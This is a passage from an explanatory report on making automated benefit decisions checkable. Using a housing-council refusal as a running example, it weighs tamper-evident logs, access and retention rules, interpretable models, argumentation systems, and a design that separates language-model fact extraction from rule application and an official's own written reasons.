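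The most awkward gap is actions that were never logged. If the official rang the neighbour from a private mobile, there is no entry to protect. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their system guarantees a complete log. It can detect that a whole batch is missing, but not that one action within a batch went unrecorded. An attacker who controls the machine that writes the log can also falsify new entries as they are written.

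Ordinary bookkeeping can help an auditor find missing records. The council could number every claim and let the auditor match the numbers against its payments and refusal letters. This would reveal a refusal with no record, but not a private telephone call.

### Who reads what

Technical measures make it possible to show different people different parts of one record. Someone still has to decide which parts, and the decision is easier if each reader gets only what their task requires. This is one way the council could divide the housing record:

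| | Claimant | Official | Auditor | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical letter | In full, since she supplied it | In full | Coded copy, for sampled cases | In full |
| Neighbour's tip | The allegation, without details that identify the neighbour | The allegation, and the name if a follow-up call is needed | Whether there was a tip, and a coded note for sampled cases | In full, in private if necessary |
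| Score | Her score, and what it would have been without the tip | In full | Scores for all cases | In full, with a rerun if disputed |
| Trace or trace summary | The parts about her claim, without details that identify the neighbour | In full | Coded copy, for sampled cases | In full |

Removing Mr Hall's diagnosis from the claimant's copy would protect nobody, because she sent in the letter. The inference that he needs help at home counted against her, and she can rebut it. That seems a good enough reason to let her see it, even though it is new information about him that the council might therefore hesitate to release.

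The council should hash the neighbour's name and the allegation as separate entries. The tribunal can then confirm that the claimant's shortened copy comes from the same record as its own full copy, and that the council removed only the name.

When the council withholds something, the court or regulator weighing the interests on both sides must be able to read it. In a closed inspection, a judge would read the whole call note without the claimant present and decide how much of it the claimant needs in order to answer it. This is an imperfect substitute for showing her the note, because she may be the only person who knows that the neighbour has quarrelled with her for years. The judge won't learn this from the note, but could at least ask her whether anyone nearby has a reason to lie.

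Inside the council, access should depend on a person's role in the case. The official deciding the claim can open the medical letter, but a colleague in parking enforcement can't. The software should also record who opened each document and why, in the same protected log as everything else. The log deters curious employees only if somebody reviews it, for example by checking each month for people who opened files in cases they had no part in.

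The table should also show how long each item is kept. The council has good reason to keep the whole record for the 13 months in which a late appeal is possible, and until any appeal ends. After that it could delete the trace, the model's summary, the attributions and the key to the coded names, along with their random values and any copies in backups. It would keep the refusal letter, the official's reasons and the hashes for longer. The auditor would have to choose and examine a sample within those 13 months, because a deleted summary cannot be recovered from its hash.

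## Would simpler models or independent written reasons serve better?

Cryptography can show that nobody altered an explanation, but the explanation may still be wrong. Some researchers would avoid this problem by using only models that people can read. Others would judge a decision by the reasons an official can defend, whatever happened inside the software.

### Rules short enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Rudin would instead build interpretable models, whose form is simple enough for people to follow. One of them predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

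1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A computer found this list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ, the penalty for each added rule, is 0.01, the computer adds a rule to the list only if that rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person.

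A model with fewer inputs leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. The authority also has no reason to collect facts the model doesn't use, which protects privacy better than redacting them later. But readable rules can also reveal personal information. Anyone who learns that this list predicted an arrest for a 30-year-old can conclude that the person has more than three earlier offences.

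### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from seeing what the models were doing, which helped them find and correct problems in the data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had recently introduced LIME, took the opposing view in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), arguing that allowing only interpretable models is often a severe limitation.

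More recent tests suggest that simpler models are usually less accurate, though often only slightly. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets. If models for benefits claims performed the same way and were given 1,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim, complex models would identify the incorrect claim in 917 pairs on average, an additive model in 900 and a linear model in 883.

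An additive model calculates a separate effect for each fact and adds these effects up, so it misses any extra effect that facts have in combination. In the earlier two-input example, a claim with both a tip and irregular earnings scored 0.80. An additive model that matched the example's other scores would give the claim only 0.60, and the council would not review it. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) reduces this problem by including joint effects for pairs of facts, which it can show as charts.

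EBMs still trail the best models. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the results of 99 methods on 38 classification datasets as Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated *d* points above another has an expected chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of beating it on a dataset, so a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026).

| Model | Elo rating | Expected chance of beating the EBM |
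|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, the highest-rated model | 1,929 | 98% |
| XGBoost, a widely used complex model | 1,340 | 60% |
| EBM | 1,268 | – |
| Linear model | 1,027 | 20% |

These ratings weaken Rudin's claim, because the strongest models are newer than the ones Rudin discussed. But Elo ratings depend on how often a model wins, not by how much, so LimiX-2 could win almost every time by a margin too small to matter to a benefits office. A council can settle the question only by testing several models on its own past benefits claims.

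An agency can't easily choose an interpretable method in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Methods that search for the simplest possible model also took much longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take effort and expertise that many organisations lack, but considers this burden smaller than the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

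Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban complex models wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker law would require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. A council could adopt the weaker version now by writing it into its contracts.

### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam tried an interpretable model on real welfare applications. Its Smart Check system, which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports identifies as an explainable boosting machine (EBM), selected applications for further investigation. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023 and the system made clear which data led to each label.

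The city found bias in early tests and revised the model. But some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. A readable model can therefore still be unfair, and an authority has to test its results as thoroughly as any other model's.

A chart also doesn't help if nobody can interpret it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that charts from EBMs and similar models are often too irregular for practitioners to compare with what they know about the subject. Koike's models, which allow only simple shapes, were about as accurate as standard additive models on six datasets and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs of variables.

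The bigger difficulty for the housing council is that its decisive evidence is a letter and a note of a telephone call. A short list of rules can use the fact that Mr Hall has a new address, but it can't find that address on page 2 of a consultant's letter. Ratings on tables of data don't show how well a model reads letters. The New York project also began with messy data, including free-text fault reports, and the team had to construct meaningful facts from it before a simple model could use them.

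### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that the law should require a justification of the decision, not just a technical explanation of the model. Nobody expects judges to describe the brain activity behind a judgment, but a judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons and can't simply note that the expert has decided. Górski likewise expects a bank that uses a credit score to set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a logical argument from them to the result.

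Górski's example is consumer credit, but the argument is at least as strong for a public authority, which needs a legal basis for refusing a benefit. A tribunal could test the housing council's justification as follows:

- *Facts.* It compares the claim that Mr Hall lives in the flat with the letter and the call note, and hears from him if necessary.
- *Law.* It checks that the rule the council cites exists, applied on the date of the decision and means what the council claims.
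- *Argument.* It checks that the facts meet every condition of the rule. If the rule requires a shared household, a car parked outside is not enough.
- *Contrary evidence.* It checks that the council dealt with the new address.

Software could do part of this. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* proposes using formal logic to check whether an agency's letter meets the legal requirements behind it. Such a check could catch a letter that refuses a benefit because of income when that income is below the limit, but it could not establish where Mr Hall lives.

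A sound justification also doesn't show how the authority chose its cases. If the council investigated only foreign claimants and refused only those who were ineligible, every letter would pass the tribunal's test, but the council would still be discriminating. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's model was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality, according to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025). An authority would therefore still need to audit its models.

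### Software that argues both sides

Prajescu and Confalonieri favour argumentation-based systems, which build arguments for and against a conclusion from stated rules. These rules are defeasible, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger argument defeats it. This suits law, where most rules have exceptions and the parties disagree about which ones apply. A precedent can become three rules, one favouring each side and a third that settles which of them prevails. The housing case might need these:

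1. If someone's car is outside a home most nights, that person lives there.
2. If someone has moved to another address, that person no longer lives at the old one.
3. If an independent document confirms the move, rule 2 prevails over rule 1.

The software would show that the first two rules both apply and that the consultant's letter resolves the conflict between them in the claimant's favour. The council could see that it would have to discredit the letter to justify a refusal. If the result had favoured the council, the claimant could see which argument she had to defeat.

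But the software can use only the arguments that somebody has written down. If no rule covers a man who can no longer drive and has left his car behind, it can't include that possibility. Someone also has to decide which arguments take priority, and a tribunal might reasonably trust a recent sighting over an old letter. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that turning cases into formal rules is complex, and that researchers still have to test these systems in real courts.

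### Separating facts, rules and reasons

A language model can find the facts needed to apply fixed rules. If the work is divided this way, the model lists each relevant fact with a document and page number, and an official checks the facts and decides any disputed ones. An ordinary program then applies the law, and the official writes the reasons.

Researchers have built parts of this. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) uses a language model to find the facts in Dutch insolvency cases and a fixed program to apply the law to them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules from legislation, with references to the source clauses, and a logic program applies those rules the same way every time.

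Suppose the claimant earns €1,800 a month, Mr Hall earns €1,400 and the household limit is €2,500. Let *h* be 1 if he lives in the flat and 0 if he doesn't. The program refuses the claim if

1,800 + *h* × 1,400 > 2,500

With *h* = 1 the total is €3,200 and the program refuses. With *h* = 0 the total is €1,800, which passes the income test. The refusal therefore depends entirely on where Mr Hall lives, and the official has to explain why they set *h* to 1.

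A tribunal can check all of this without a reasoning trace. It can open the cited pages, compare the rule with the legislation, redo the calculation and read the official's reasons for believing the neighbour. The record also exposes less personal data than a trace would. No rule uses Mr Hall's diagnosis, so it can stay in the consultant's letter, although the record must still include his address and income.

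Errors can enter in several places:

- *The model misses a fact.* A page number shows where a fact came from, but nothing on the list reveals that the new address is absent. The council could require an entry for "other addresses found for the partner", and have the official search the file whenever the model enters "none".
- *The model makes a judgement that looks like a fact.* "Mr Hall lives in the flat (call note, page 1)" resembles a date copied from a form, but it decides the case.
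- *The program contains the wrong rule.* If the language model drafted the rule and left out an exception, every affected claim will be wrong. Lawyers can at least check the rule once before anyone uses it, while somebody has to check the facts in each case.
- *The official confirms the list without reading the file*, as people who work with automated systems tend to do.

*Machina Pauliana* tested its system on ten judgments about whether a transaction that harmed creditors could be undone. In one case, all three language models wrongly found it unproven that the debtor had known about the harm. The program applied the law to this finding and incorrectly concluded that the transaction had to stand.

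### Are an official's reasons any more honest?

Officials can also make up their minds first and find reasons later. Górski concedes that biases and intuitions influence judges and differ from the reasons in their judgments. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) notes that people are not very good at explaining their decisions, and cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that holding machines to a higher standard is a double standard. On this view, an official's letter may be no more faithful than a reasoning trace.

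The usual reply is that a tribunal can ask the official why they believed the neighbour over the consultant, and whether they would have refused the claim if the car had not been there. The official may face discipline for a dishonest answer, and the council has to answer for the decision. A language model can also respond to questions, but its response is newly generated text, and the model bears no responsibility if it is false. Müller similarly thinks the aim for now should be that people who use AI can explain their own decisions. Expecting an AI system to explain its reasoning would mean attributing far more moral autonomy to it than people now do.

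This reply is more convincing about responsibility than about honesty. An official who has decided hundreds of claims since may not remember this one, and could sincerely give a reason they didn't have at the time. The council could reduce this risk by having officials record their view of the disputed fact, with a page reference, before they see any recommendation. A tribunal could then compare the final reasons with that note. Officials would have to read the evidence first, so the council would save less time than it hoped.

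### Choosing between them

| | Accuracy | Personal data exposed | Ease of checking | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable scoring model | Often close to a complex model on tables of facts, but can't read letters | Little if it uses few facts, though its rules may reveal some of them | Easy for a short list of rules, harder for dozens of charts | Expert time to build, little to run |
| Official's own justification | Depends on the official's care and skill | The facts that the reasons rely on | Easy in one case, but doesn't reveal biased selection | Staff time for every decision |
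| Argumentation-based system | Depends on the facts and on how complete the rules are | The facts on both sides, including other people's | Easy to see which argument prevailed and why | Lawyers' time to write and update rules |
| Divided design | Reliable for calculations if the rules are right, but no better than the facts it receives | The facts the rules use, without a trace | Easy to check each step, harder to spot a missing fact | Building the rules, plus staff time to check facts and write reasons |

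The council could use both an interpretable model to choose which claims to review and the divided design to decide them. This would suit the evidence, since the model would work on tables of facts and an official would handle the letters.

The extra work need not be expensive. If checking the facts and writing the reasons took another 20 minutes per refusal, 3,000 refusals a year would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one full-time job. The council could reduce this by spending most of the time on claims that depend on a disputed fact. If a claimant's own payslips alone put her over the limit, the official only has to check the figures and the sum.
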